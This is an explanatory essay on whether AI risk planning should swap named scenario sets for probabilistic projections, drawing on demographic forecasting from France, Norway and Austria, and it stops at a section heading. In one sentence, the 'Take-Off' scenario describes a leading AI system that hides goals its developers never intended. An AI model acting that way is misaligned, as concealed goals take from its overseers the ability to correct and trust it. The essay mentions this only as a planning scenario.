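# Should AI risk planning replace named scenarios with probabilistic projections?

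## What scenario sets and probabilistic projections are

Governments and research groups that plan for artificial intelligence mostly use scenario sets. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, usually with a name, and a set is a handful of scenarios that differ sharply from one another. Britain's official set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026), has five, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", and treats the likelihood of each as out of scope. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, also has five, which it built from two variables: how fast AI progresses, and whether a few actors or many control its development (Wolf, 2025, *Advanced AI Futures*).

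A ministry can use such a set to check whether its retraining budget would be enough if AI displaced workers quickly, but the set doesn't show how much to spend preparing for that scenario compared with the others.

Demographers have long worked in a similar way. Statistical agencies publish high, medium and low figures for a country's future population. Since the early 1980s, some demographers have argued that a probability distribution should replace the three figures, and others have resisted.

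### How demographers project a population

Official projections normally use the cohort-component method, which the demographer P.K. Whelpton developed in the 1930s. IUSSP's *Cohort-component population projections*, a teaching page from the international union of population scientists, gives the balancing equation behind it:

P(t+n) = P(t) + B − D + I − E

Here P(t) is the population now and P(t+n) is the population n years later. B and D are the births and deaths in between, and I and E are the immigrants and emigrants. The method applies the equation separately to each cohort (people born in the same few years) because the chances of having a child or dying change with age.

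A projection for Sweden from 1993 is a small example, using figures that the blogger piyushx23 takes from a demography textbook. It covers only women and girls and leaves out migration. Sweden had 293,395 girls under five. A life table, which records the risk of dying at each age, implies that 99.93% of them would live another five years, giving about 293,190 girls aged five to nine in 1998. The same calculation moves every other age group forward five years. The 285,209 women aged 20 to 24 had an average of 0.0908 children each per year, or about 25,900 babies a year. Repeating this for each childbearing age and adding up the five years gives total births, and the girls among them who survive become the new under-fives. An official projection does this for both sexes, adds net migration (arrivals minus departures) by age, and repeats the calculation from the new population until it reaches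 the target year.

For a whole country, the steps reduce to births minus deaths plus net migration. *Population projections for 2070*, published in June 2026 by Insee, France's national statistics institute, projects a yearly average of 607,000 births, 701,000 deaths and 150,000 net migrants from 2026 to 2037, so the population would grow by 56,000 a year.

The main difficulty in projecting a population is deciding what values to give fertility, mortality and migration decades ahead, as Insee's demographers explain in a note for France's pensions council, the COR (2026). Once those values are set, the arithmetic is easy.

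### Variants

A variant is one of a few alternative projections that an agency makes by changing those values. Blanpain and Buisson (2016), in *Projections de population à l’horizon 2070*, gave each component a low, a central and a high value. For fertility they used the total fertility rate, the average number of children per woman implied by one year's birth rates. They projected that France would have 66.1 million people in 2070 with all the low values, 76.5 million with the central values and 87.6 million with all the high values. The table compares their figures with those Insee published ten years later.

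| | 2016 low | 2016 central | 2016 high | 2026 low | 2026 central | 2026 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total fertility rate | 1.8 | 1.95 | 2.1 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.70 |
| Women's life expectancy in 2070 (years) | 90 | 93 | 96 | 86.5 | 89.5 | 92.5 |
| Net migration per year | 20,000 | 70,000 | 120,000 | 70,000 | 150,000 | 230,000 |
| Population in 2070 (millions) | 66.1 | 76.5 | 87.6 | 54.6 | 65.9 | 78.3 |

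The middle variant is the projection in which every component is at its central value. Agencies also call it the medium variant, the main series or the central scenario.

None of these figures has a probability attached. Keilman (2020), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, points out that nobody can tell whether the chance that France's population will be between 66.1 and 87.6 million is 30, 60 or 90%. According to the US National Academies, agencies usually choose the high and low variants to mark the limits of what they consider likely, but rarely claim any scientific level of confidence for the range.

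The French figures show why someone might want stated probabilities. The central projection for 2070 dropped from 76.5 million in 2016 to 68.1 million in Insee's *68.1 million inhabitants in 2070* (2021), and then to 65.9 million in 2026, slightly below the low variant from 2016. The new high assumption for fertility is below the old low one, while the new low assumption for migration equals the old central one. These are revised projections, and the actual 2070 population won't be known for decades. But even if France does end up with 65.9 million people, we won't be able to tell whether the 2016 set was badly wrong or whether something happened that its makers thought had a one in ten chance, because they never stated a chance.

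Insee calls every combination of its values a scenario, so three values for each of three components give 27 scenarios. Other demographers use the word more strictly. Lutz (1995), in *Scenario Analysis in Population Projection*, traces it from the theatre, where it meant a plot outline, to Herman Kahn's 1962 book about nuclear war, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*. For Lutz, a scenario may describe an unlikely future, but it is essential that its assumptions do not contradict each other. He accepts systematic combinations like Insee's as a way to see which assumption matters most, but he thinks the word's original meaning was closer to a story in which one social change, such as rapid modernisation, moves fertility and mortality together. AI scenario sets consist of such stories.

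### Sample paths and percentiles

A probabilistic projection, sometimes called a stochastic projection or forecast, gives a probability distribution over outcomes. Population forecasters usually make one by running the cohort-component method hundreds or thousands of times. For each run, a computer randomly draws a future course for fertility, mortality and migration from distributions the forecaster fixed beforehand, then calculates the resulting population. Each simulated future is called a sample path.

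The research project Uncertain Population of Europe did this 3,000 times for each of 18 countries, starting from the population on 1 January 2003. Keilman reports its results for metropolitan France, which excludes the overseas territories. The median simulated population for 2050 was 67.7 million, with half the paths above it and half below. Without the 300 smallest and 300 largest values, the simulated populations range from 56.5 to 82.2 million. This range is an 80% prediction interval because it contains 2,400 of the 3,000 paths. The 80% is its coverage probability, the probability that the outcome falls inside the range. A planner concerned with another threshold, such as 75 million, can estimate the probability of exceeding it by counting the paths above it and dividing by 3,000.

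The mode is the most likely value, the peak of the distribution. It can differ from the median, which the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. In the French case, the interval extends 14.5 million above the median but only 11.2 million below it. When the longer tail is on the high side like this, the mode is usually somewhat lower than the median.

Forecasters also choose the coverage probability. Keilman found authors using 67%, 80% and 95%. A 95% interval is much wider than the other two because it includes more extreme cases.

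The results depend on the input distributions. Forecasters can build these from the errors of past projections, from statistical models of how birth and death rates have fluctuated, or from ranges that experts supply (an expert-elicited error distribution). The choice can greatly change the width of the interval. Keilman compares the French interval for 2050, which is 25.7 million wide after 47 years, with Costemalle's 80% interval for 2070, which runs from 68.1 to 75.0 million and is only 6.9 million wide after 46 years. Costemalle used Bayesian methods, which treat a probability as a degree of belief and combine expert opinion with data. Insee's 2026 central figure of 65.9 million is already below Costemalle's interval.

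So a probabilistic projection can look as bad as a set of variants after a few years. What it does allow is a test. If a forecaster issues many independent 80% intervals, about 80% of them should turn out to contain the true value. Statisticians call this agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies calibration. They also grade single forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that compares the whole distribution with what happened. The simplest one that Keilman applies is

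VS = σ² + (μ − y)²

where μ is the mean of the forecast distribution, σ² its variance (a measure of spread) and y the outcome. Lower scores are better. Take a forecast with a mean of 60 million and a standard deviation (σ) of 2 million. If the population turns out to be 63 million, it scores 4 + 9 = 13. A vaguer forecast with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5 million scores 25 + 9 = 34. The rule thus charges a forecaster for missing and also for hedging.

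### Projection or forecast?

Most agencies insist that they publish projections. *Dealing with uncertainty in population forecasting* (de Beer, 2000) defines a projection as what follows if certain assumptions hold, and a forecast as the forecaster's best guess at what will happen. A projection based on the most probable assumptions is therefore a forecast. Insee writes that its projections "are not forecasts", but in the same paragraph it calls the central assumption for each component the most likely one, which makes its central scenario a forecast by de Beer's definition.

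According to Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, nobody carefully distinguished projections from forecasts until the mid-1940s, when births rose unexpectedly and the official figures turned out to be badly wrong. The agencies were embarrassed, but demand for the numbers was too strong for them to stop publishing. They called the numbers "projections" because an agency that has only worked through stated assumptions cannot be blamed when the future differs. Readers still took the numbers as forecasts, reasoning that a census office would not publish assumptions it thought unreasonable. Keyfitz called the arrangement a fiction that "served a valuable purpose".

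De Beer wanted agencies to give up the word "projection". He agreed with Keilman that an agency's professionals can judge the plausibility of an assumption better than the average reader can, and concluded that agencies should publish a forecast and say how uncertain it is. The choice of word matters to the dispute over probabilities because an agency that publishes a "forecast" has to expect questions about its likely error, which it can decline to answer if it calls the result a "projection".

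### The dispute, and why it bears on AI

Nathan Keyfitz summed up the case for probabilities in 1981, when he wrote that demographers cannot be held responsible for getting the population wrong 20 years ahead, but can be held responsible for warning the public "what the error of our estimates is likely to be". *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?* (Lutz and Goldstein, 2004) opens its introduction with this passage.

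Keyfitz and Michael Stoto both measured the errors in old United Nations projections. According to Keilman (1998), the errors were large where populations were growing fast and in forecasts from the early 1950s. *The Accuracy of Population Projections* (Stoto 1979), the working paper that became Stoto's 1983 article, shows how to turn a record like this into a range. Stoto measured error as the gap between the projected and the actual average growth rate. In 1950 the US Census Bureau had projected 210 million Americans for 1975, or growth of 1.29% a year. Actual growth was 1.36%, an error of −0.07 percentage points. Across 21 such comparisons the standard deviation was 0.54 points, and Stoto used the spread of past errors to put confidence intervals around new projections. He also found that every projection from 1945 and 1950 was too low and every later one too high, because the forecasters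 had not expected the baby boom and then did not expect it to end. Errors that come in runs like this provide less information than 21 independent errors would.

*Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting* (Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues, 2003) lists probabilistic papers going back to one by Alho and Spencer in 1985. Ronald Lee and Shripad Tuljapurkar's *Stochastic population forecasts for the United States* (1994) used American data back to 1900 to forecast as far as 2065. Its expected totals agreed closely with the Census Bureau's medium projections, and its 95% intervals came close to the Bureau's high and low ones. In 1998 Statistics Netherlands became the first official agency to adopt probabilistic projections, and a few others have done so since.

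Population projection is a useful comparison for AI planning because the people involved are in similar positions. An official body publishes figures about an uncertain future, and departments have to use them when committing money, to pensions and schools in one case and to jobs or security in the other. Demographers have also had time to find out how accurate their projections were. In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of 6.28 billion for 2000. The National Academies compared this with the UN's 1998 projection of 6.06 billion for the same year and put the error at 3.6%. Other UN world projections of recent decades missed by between 1 and 7%.

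The comparison may still fail because a population projection starts from a count of people, many of whom will still be in the population at the end. Insee projects that France will have between 47 and 51 people aged 65 or over per 100 of working age in 2040, however it varies the assumptions, because nearly everyone concerned has already been born. Nobody has a comparable count of how well states cooperate on AI, or several decades of old AI projections to measure errors from.

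There are three positions on what planners should do. The first is to replace scenarios and variants with probability distributions, so that users can see how likely each range of outcomes is. The second is to keep scenarios without probabilities. Its supporters argue that AI is a case of deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on the odds or even the range of outcomes, so a percentage would give a false impression of knowledge. The third, which Sanderson and colleagues worked out for population, is to combine the two in conditional probabilistic forecasts, which give the distribution of an outcome if some condition holds, such as fertility staying low.

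## The case for replacing variants with probabilities

The argument for probabilities starts from Keyfitz's view that forecasters owe the public an estimate of their likely error. People who want to replace variants with probabilistic projections argue that high and low variants don't pay this debt. They have much less of a quarrel with the middle variant. Lutz and Goldstein grant that medium projections have generally been impressively accurate, and Keilman (2023), in *Can We Rely on Projections of the Immigrant Population*, writes that the aim of a probabilistic forecast is not greater accuracy but a better picture of the uncertainty. The complaint is about the figures on either side of the middle one. Lutz and Goldstein list four faults:

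- Many agencies vary only fertility and ignore uncertainty about deaths and migration.
- The agencies don't state the probability that the outcome will fall between the high and low figures.
- Adding up the high variants of many countries assumes that all of them reach their extremes at once.
- Variants usually follow smooth paths, so they leave out baby booms and busts, which put bulges in the age structure.

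### How much does the range cover?

Statistics Norway's 1999 projection put the number of children aged 6 to 12 in 2010 at between 401,000 and 436,000, depending on whether women had 1.5 or 2.1 children on average. In *Norway's Uncertain Demographic Future*, Keilman, Pham and Hetland (2001) consider what this range means for someone planning primary schools. If there is a 90% chance that the number will fall within the range, the planner can build and hire largely as planned. If the chance is 30%, the number will probably fall outside it, and the planner needs much more flexibility, for example by renting classrooms instead of building them.

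Agencies sometimes answer that the high and low variants were never confidence limits. Lutz and Scherbov (1997), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Expert-Based Probabilistic Population Projections in the Case of Austria*, think this answer helps no one. Users who see three lines marked high, medium and low will take them for a range of uncertainty, because there is no other logical way to read them, and will then ask how likely the outcome is to fall within that range.

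In *Why population forecasts should be probabilistic*, Keilman, Pham and Hetland (2002) simulated Norway's population 5,000 times from 1996 to 2050, with the central values set to match the official medium variant, and measured how often the simulated values fell between the official high and low. For the total fertility rate, the coverage was 46% in 2010, 31% in 2030 and 24% in 2050. It fell because the official range stayed at 1.5 to 2.1 children per woman from 2010 onwards, while the simulated rates kept spreading out. The same variants covered about 60% of the simulated outcomes for total population in 2050, and 64% for men's life expectancy. A user who assumed that the official range covered about 60% of outcomes for every variable would therefore have been badly wrong about fertility.

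These percentages depend on the fertility model. Without limits, it gave a 2.5% chance that Norwegian women would average more than 6.1 children in 2050, because it didn't account for the baby boom of the 1950s. Keilman and colleagues therefore discarded every simulated path that went above 4 children or below 0.5. Those limits were a judgement call, and others would have changed the 24%. The model has better support over shorter periods. They compared twelve Norwegian forecasts from 1969 to 1996 with what happened, and after 15 years the middle two-thirds of the errors covered a band 1.1 children wide. The model's band was 0.9 wide, so if anything it was slightly too narrow.

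A range of the same width can also be more likely to contain the outcome in one country than in another. In Lutz and Goldstein's collection, Keilman and Pham measured the errors in official Nordic fertility forecasts. For forecasts ten years ahead, the standard deviation of the error was 0.42 children per woman in Norway and 0.20 in Finland. In the early 1990s, Western European agencies published fertility ranges 0.3 to 0.6 children wide for about ten years ahead. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a range 0.6 wide would contain the outcome about 53% of the time in Norway and 87% of the time in Finland.

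### Norway's pensioners

An agency can address the complaint about fertility by varying the other components too, as Insee does. Statistics Norway did this but ran into a different problem. Its high-growth variant combined many births with long lives, and its low-growth variant combined few births with shorter lives. This gives a wide spread for the total population, but pay-as-you-go pensions depend instead on the old-age dependency ratio, the number of older people per person of working age, because today's workers pay for today's pensioners.

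Keilman and colleagues give the official figures for people aged 67 and over and for the ratio. The middle row below is the first divided by the second.

| Norway in 2050 | Low growth | High growth |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 67 and over | 911,000 | 1,244,000 |
| People aged 20 to 66 | about 2.50 million | about 3.46 million |
| Old-age dependency ratio | 0.364 | 0.360 |

The high-growth variant has 37% more elderly people but also 38% more people of working age, so the ratio of elderly to working-age people hardly changes. A finance minister looking at these two variants would conclude that the ratio for 2050 was known to within half a percentage point. In the simulations, the odds were only two to one that it would fall between 0.31 and 0.44. Assuming a normal distribution with that spread, the chance that the ratio falls between 0.360 and 0.364 is about 2%.

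Neither variant combines few births with long lives, which is the combination that would hurt the pension system. As a rough extreme, dividing the larger number of elderly people by the smaller number of workers gives a ratio of 0.50, while the opposite pairing gives 0.26. Statistics Norway had assumed that births and life expectancy always rise together, but Keilman and colleagues found no evidence of such a link in a country like Norway.

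This also matters for policy. A 1998 simulation of the Norwegian pension system projected that the contribution rate would rise from 16% to 23% by 2030. Changing the assumptions about disability and women's employment gave results between 21% and 25%, a range equal to about 16% of the central figure. The two-thirds interval for the dependency ratio in 2030 is 18% wide. Keilman and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the population would probably obscure the effect of labour market changes.

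A distribution can also show which forecasts are nearly certain and which are not. Norway's ratio was 0.23, and the simulations gave almost no chance that it would be lower in 2040. But the interval for the number of under-20s in 2030 was so wide that Keilman and colleagues call the forecast "not very informative". A planner can therefore commit to preparing for an older population and stay flexible about schools.

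The simulations did not forecast the total population very well. Their 80% interval for 2025 was 4.3 to 5.4 million people, and their median for 2050 was 4.8 million. According to Keilman, Norway already had 5.4 million people in January 2022, 819,000 of them immigrants. The 2002 study had held migration constant in each simulated path from 2000 onwards, because the intervals otherwise became very wide. In hindsight, migration looks like the wrong place to reduce the uncertainty.

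### Adding up the highs

The United Nations used to produce its high variant for the world by assuming high fertility in every country at once. Lutz and Scherbov call this very unreasonable, since some countries will be above the assumed average and others below, and the differences will partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on the correlation between the countries' errors.

Take ten regions of equal size. Each has a forecast error with standard deviation σ, and each region's high variant lies kσ above its medium. Adding the ten highs gives a total that is 10kσ above the medium total. But the standard deviation of the total is

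σ√(10 + 90ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two regions (there are 90 ordered pairs). A "high" for the total that is as likely as the high for one region would therefore lie only kσ√(10 + 90ρ) above the medium. Dividing one by the other shows how far simple addition overstates the spread:

10 / √(10 + 90ρ)

The factor is 3.2 if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but only 1.17 if ρ is 0.7. Suppose each region has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding its high variant. The chance that the total exceeds the sum of the high variants is then about 1 in 40,000 if the errors are independent, and about 1 in 15 if ρ is 0.7, which is not far from the 1 in 10 a casual reader would assume.

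Lutz and Scherbov write that the world is "by orders of magnitude" less likely to hit its high variant than a single country is. This is right if countries' forecast errors are independent, but exaggerated if they are strongly correlated. The errors are certainly not independent. Fertility fell quickly in many Western countries in the 1970s and surprised forecasters in most of them. Keilman and Pham (2004), in *Empirical errors and predicted errors in fertility, mortality and migration forecasts*, analysed how errors correlate between countries in forecasts that 14 European agencies had made since 1950. An agency that publishes only variants cannot use such results, because its variants assume a correlation of 1.

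The problem also arises within a single country, where it makes prediction intervals less convenient than variants. In the Norwegian simulations, the 95% interval for the total population in 2050 runs from 3.20 to 7.29 million. Adding up the lower and upper limits for each five-year age group of men and women gives 2.77 to 8.00 million, which is too wide. Users of prediction intervals therefore can't add up rows in a printed table, as they can with ordinary variants. Keilman and colleagues accept this and say that agencies should publish a database from which users can construct the interval for whatever age group they need.

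### Turning Austria's variants into a distribution

Lutz and Scherbov wanted a method that a statistical office could adopt without changing much of its practice. They started from the Austrian Central Statistical Office's 1996 projection, for which an inter-agency meeting had discussed high, central and low values in the usual way. The office had not set a low value for life expectancy, so Lutz and Scherbov added one that mirrored the high value.

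| Official assumption | Level at the time | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total fertility rate from 2010 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Men's life expectancy in 2030 | 74 | 76 | 79 | 82 |
| Women's life expectancy in 2030 | 80 | 83 | 85 | 87 |
| Net migration per year | | 10,000 | 17,000 | 24,000 |

Lutz and Scherbov then assumed that each low-to-high range covers 90% of possible cases and that the cases follow a normal distribution. The middle 90% of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean, so for fertility the standard deviation is 0.3 / 1.645, or about 0.18 children. In each of 1,000 runs, a computer drew one value each for fertility, mortality and migration, joined each present level to the drawn level with a straight line, and calculated the population by the cohort-component method.

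In 1995 Austria had 8.04 million people, and 31 people over 60 for every 100 aged 15 to 60. The simulations gave the following percentiles. For example, 20% of the runs fell below the value in the 20% column.

| | 2.5% | 20% | Median | 80% | 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population in 2025 (millions) | 7.77 | 8.09 | 8.33 | 8.55 | 8.86 |
| Population in 2050 (millions) | 6.48 | 7.26 | 7.84 | 8.43 | 9.22 |
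| Elderly per 100 working-age adults, 2040 | 57 | 62 | 66 | 71 | 77 |
| Elderly per 100 working-age adults, 2050 | 55 | 63 | 69 | 76 | 88 |

It was unclear from the runs whether the population would be larger or smaller in 2050 (it was smaller in about 60% of them). Ageing was much more certain, since even the 2.5% column shows a huge increase in the number of elderly people per worker.

Lutz and Scherbov used the 2040 row to show what a government could do with such a table that it couldn't do with a high and a low variant. Austria was considering a reform of its pension system, which already took a quarter of its money from the general budget. To have an 80% chance of surviving in 2040, the new system would have to be able to support 71 elderly people per 100 working-age adults. To have a 97.5% chance, it would have to support 77. Politicians could also use the table to estimate how long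 a given system would last. One that breaks down at 60 per 100 has a 60% chance of having broken down by 2030, and only about a 5% chance of lasting until 2050.

The obvious weak point is the assumption that the Austrian officials' range covered 90% of cases. The officials never said so, and an expert who supplies a range may not know whether it covers 85% or 95%. Lutz and Scherbov therefore reran the simulations assuming 85% and 95%. In 2030 the middle 60% of the runs spanned 0.73 million people if the official ranges covered 85% of cases, 0.58 million at 90%, and 0.57 million at 95%. They concluded that it makes practically no difference whether experts mean 90% or 95%.

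That result is strange. Moving from 90% to 95% cuts the standard deviation of each input by 16% (1.645/1.960 ≈ 0.84), while moving from 85% to 90% cuts it by about an eighth. The spread of the results should shrink in roughly the same proportions, which would put the last figure near 0.49 million. Random variation between sets of 1,000 runs is too small to explain the gap. Their explanation, that the normal distribution has disproportionately long tails in the 85% case, doesn't account for it either. The advice on pensions still holds, though. If we rescale the distances from the median in 2040 by the expected amounts, the ratio for an 80% chance of survival stays between about 70 and 71, and the ratio for 97.5% moves between about 76 and 79.

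A second test dealt with booms and busts. In the Norwegian simulations, 19% of the paths had a year before 2050 with more than 3 children per woman, which no official variant allowed for. The Austrian method has no such years because each run follows a straight line. Ronald Lee had objected that straight lines could not correctly represent the future age structure, so Lutz and Scherbov built an alternative in which the rates fluctuate, with 80% of any deviation carrying over to the next five-year period.

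The wandering paths spread out more at first. In 2010 the standard deviation of the dependency ratio was 0.008 for them, against 0.004 for the straight lines. By 2050 the straight lines had spread out more, with a standard deviation for the total population of 0.68 million, against 0.47 million for the wandering paths. Fertility that stays high for decades keeps adding people, while ups and downs partly cancel. Lutz and Scherbov took the result as reassurance that their straight-line method is on the safe side in the long run. They admitted that it could embarrass an agency if the real birth rate left the published range after two or three years, and suggested widening the range faster at the start. However, a government that builds reserves for a spread 44% too wide is spending money that it could have used elsewhere.

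The projection did worse against the actual population than in either test. Austria passed 9 million inhabitants in 2022, which is above the 97.5% figure for 2025. Immigration had run far above the official range of 10,000 to 24,000 a year, and converting that range into a normal distribution did not correct it. Attaching a probability to a bad assumption only makes it possible to see how far off the assumption was.

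### Planning for a percentile

Politicians using the Austrian table must still choose between 71 and 77, and the argument for probabilities is incomplete without a way to make that choice. Keilman and colleagues point out that a forecast that is too low may cost a school planner a different amount from one that is too high. Hiring teachers at short notice, for example, may cost more, or less, than having a few too many. Whenever the two costs differ, the planner should not use the medium forecast. Keilman repeats the point two decades later and adds that the best figure may be slightly or much higher than the most likely one, depending on the expected variation.

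The exact rule takes only a few lines to derive. Let Cu be the cost of each unit that the planner needed and didn't prepare (underpreparing), and Co the cost of each unit prepared and not needed (overpreparing). Let F(q) be the probability that the need turns out to be no more than q. Now consider preparing one more unit. With probability 1 − F(q) someone needs it, and the planner saves Cu. With probability F(q) it stands idle, and the planner loses Co. The extra unit is worth having as long as

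(1 − F(q)) × Cu > F(q) × Co

and the planner should stop where the two sides are equal, which is where

F(q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

So the planner should prepare for the percentile Cu/(Cu + Co) of the distribution. If the two costs are equal, this is the median. If a missing school place costs three times as much as an empty one, it is 3/(3 + 1), or the 75th percentile. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after the seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

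To apply the rule to the Norwegian range of 401,000 to 436,000 schoolchildren, a planner needs to know how likely the range is to contain the outcome, which the published figures don't include. Suppose the cost ratio is three to one and the numbers follow a normal distribution around the medium forecast of 419,000. If the range has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, the planner should prepare for about 426,000 children. If the chance is 60%, the number rises to 433,000, and if it is 30%, to 450,000, well above the official high variant.

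For the Austrian pensions, the rule converts a choice of safety level into a ratio of costs. Someone who picks 80% is treating each unit of shortfall as four times as expensive as a unit of unneeded capacity, and someone who picks 97.5% is treating it as 39 times as expensive. It is easier to have a sensible political argument about those ratios than about whether to "use the high variant". The rule assumes that costs rise in proportion to the size of the miss, which is false if a pension system collapses past some threshold. It also assumes that the planner decides once, which is false if a government can adjust contributions every few years. Keilman and colleagues think an ordinary forecast is good enough for planning up to about five years ahead.

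The Norwegian parliament already gets percentiles when it votes on large purchases. *Norges anskaffelse av F-35 kampfly*, a Norwegian Ministry of Defence note on buying 56 fighter jets with weapons and logistics, gives an expected cost of 61 billion kroner in 2011 prices (P50) and a P85 figure of 72 billion, which includes a reserve for uncertainty. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *R-108/25 The State project model* (2025), the total budget of a state investment above 1 billion kroner is now normally set at P85, the amount that gives an 85% chance of avoiding an overrun, minus a list of possible savings. By the rule above, a P85 budget fits a government that thinks a krone of overrun does nearly six times as much harm as a krone of unused budget.

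The jets also show the limits of this approach. NewsinEnglish.no's *New fighter jets costing even more* (2021) reports that the estimate had reached about 90.2 billion kroner for 52 aircraft by October 2021. It attributes most of the latest increase to the exchange rate, which had ranged from 5.4 to 11.4 kroner to the dollar since parliament approved the purchase in 2012. Part of the gap between 72 and 90 billion is ordinary inflation, and a P85 budget should be exceeded about one time in seven, so one overrun proves little. But a P85 figure is only as good as the distribution behind it, and the analysts would have needed a very wide one for the krone.

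### What the argument would ask of AI planners

Lutz and Goldstein recommend that people interested in uncertainty use either scenarios without probabilities, to test how sensitive a plan is, or full probabilistic projections. They object to ranges that look like statements about likelihood but aren't. Britain's *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves likelihood out of scope, so it meets their recommendation as long as departments use it only to test plans. It no longer does when an official treats the five scenarios as the limits of what could happen, or the middle one as the forecast.

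Suppose a labour ministry can pay 1 billion for a retraining programme that would save 20 billion if AI displaced workers quickly, and nothing otherwise. The programme is worth paying for if the chance of quick displacement is above 5%. A ministry that turns it down is acting as though the chance is lower, even if nobody has written down a number. So for someone who accepts the demographers' argument, leaving probabilities out of the scenarios means that budget officials rely on their own unstated estimates, which nobody can check.

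So the ministry would need a distribution, which means first choosing something countable, such as the number of people who lose their jobs to AI and need retraining by 2030. A scenario like "Take-Off" can't have a percentile. Forecasters would then have to let every important cause vary. The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from the pace of progress and the concentration of development, and a labour ministry would also want to know what happens if firms adopt the systems faster or slower than expected. The causes should also be free to combine in awkward ways, since the Norwegian pension example shows that pushing them all to their extremes together can make the quantity that matters look almost certain.

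Several of the Austrian and Norwegian lessons would carry over with changes. Companies in many countries use models from the same few developers, so a shock to employment would probably hit those countries at about the same time. That suggests forecast errors would be highly correlated across countries, so adding up national worst cases would overstate the world total by much less than if the errors were independent. Sudden jumps and stalls probably matter more for AI than for population, where even a baby boom takes decades to affect the pension system. A retraining programme large enough on average over ten years could still be far too small in the two years when people need it.

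Finally, the ministry would have to state what it costs to provide too few or too many training places. If a displaced worker with no place costs the state four times as much as an empty place, the ministry should fund enough places for the 80th percentile of the projected number of workers needing retraining. Keyfitz's duty would fall on the forecasters, who would have to publish the whole distribution and accept that others will check it later. Demographers now have about 25 years of data to check their forecasts against, according to *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts* (2026). Critics reply that any percentage for AI would be false precision. Lutz and Goldstein answer the same objection about population by saying that users should read the stated ranges as indicative, not as exact objective probabilities.

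## The case for keeping named scenarios

Many people who plan for AI doubt that anyone can supply the probability distribution that percentiles require. They would rather give a ministry a few detailed futures and ask whether its plans would work in each. Britain's *AI Scenarios 2030* is the main current example. The Government Office for Science published it in June 2026 as a shared baseline for all departments, so it's a fair test of what named scenarios can do.

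### From 32 futures to five

The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023, in time for Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, and consulted more than 70 experts. The team chose five uncertainties that matter a lot for the future of AI and that nobody can predict well: how capable the systems become, who owns them and can use them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how well countries cooperate. For each, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 possible combinations.

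The team then checked every outcome against every other and discarded combinations containing outcomes that couldn't occur together, a technique called morphological analysis. This saves work because one impossible pair eliminates 8 of the 32 combinations, whatever the outcomes of the other three uncertainties. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the five most likely.

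For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote all the scenarios and treated the effect on jobs and the spread of the technology as separate uncertainties, for a total of six. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

| | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
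| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative, so a 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of 2026. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 and firms give AI little autonomy. Progress slows just as much in "Open Frontier", but anyone can download systems nearly as good as the best, and criminals do. AI can do most of what a remote worker does in both "Augmented Growth", where it mostly assists people, and "Transformation Economy", where it mostly replaces them. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading system hides goals its developers never intended.

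The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios in similar steps, but with more starting material. It narrowed 25 factors to nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Nine questions allow 512 combinations. The researchers removed those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with comments from 20 experts. The Centre's *The future of AI* presents the final five scenarios, Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings.

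The researchers had a lot of discretion over which futures to call "irrelevant". They left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows, even though they didn't think these unlikely, because they considered misuse more useful for policymakers to think about. Counting the scenarios to judge how dangerous open models are would therefore give a skewed answer.

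### Why the scenarios carry no probabilities

The Government Office for Science leaves likelihoods out because it regards the future of AI as a case of deep uncertainty. An insurer with records of a million drivers can calculate the risk of a crash. In the office's view, nobody can do the same for AI, and collecting more data won't help.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, came to a similar decision. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They found too little evidence to rule any of them out, and the experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace. The plausible outcomes for 2030 ranged from AI with roughly the capabilities of 2025 to systems that broadly surpass humans.

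The claim that more data won't help is too strong, though, because three years of data did narrow the range of scenarios. The 2023 set included one called "AI Disappoints". Three years later the Government Office for Science replaced it with "Slow Burn", explaining that AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive.

The scenarios' design is a better reason to leave percentages out. The scenarios overlap, since the real future may contain parts of several or move from one to another. Their probabilities therefore needn't add up to 100%, and in 2031 people could argue indefinitely over which one had happened, so no scoring rule could grade a forecaster who had put 30% on "Open Frontier". The scenarios also leave out anything the UK government might do, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. *AI 2030 Scenarios*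 (Government Office for Science, 2025), the published version of the first set, calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so the probability that any of these scenarios comes true as written is close to zero.

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about the decisions that lead to each future, not about which future is more probable.

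### What a story keeps together

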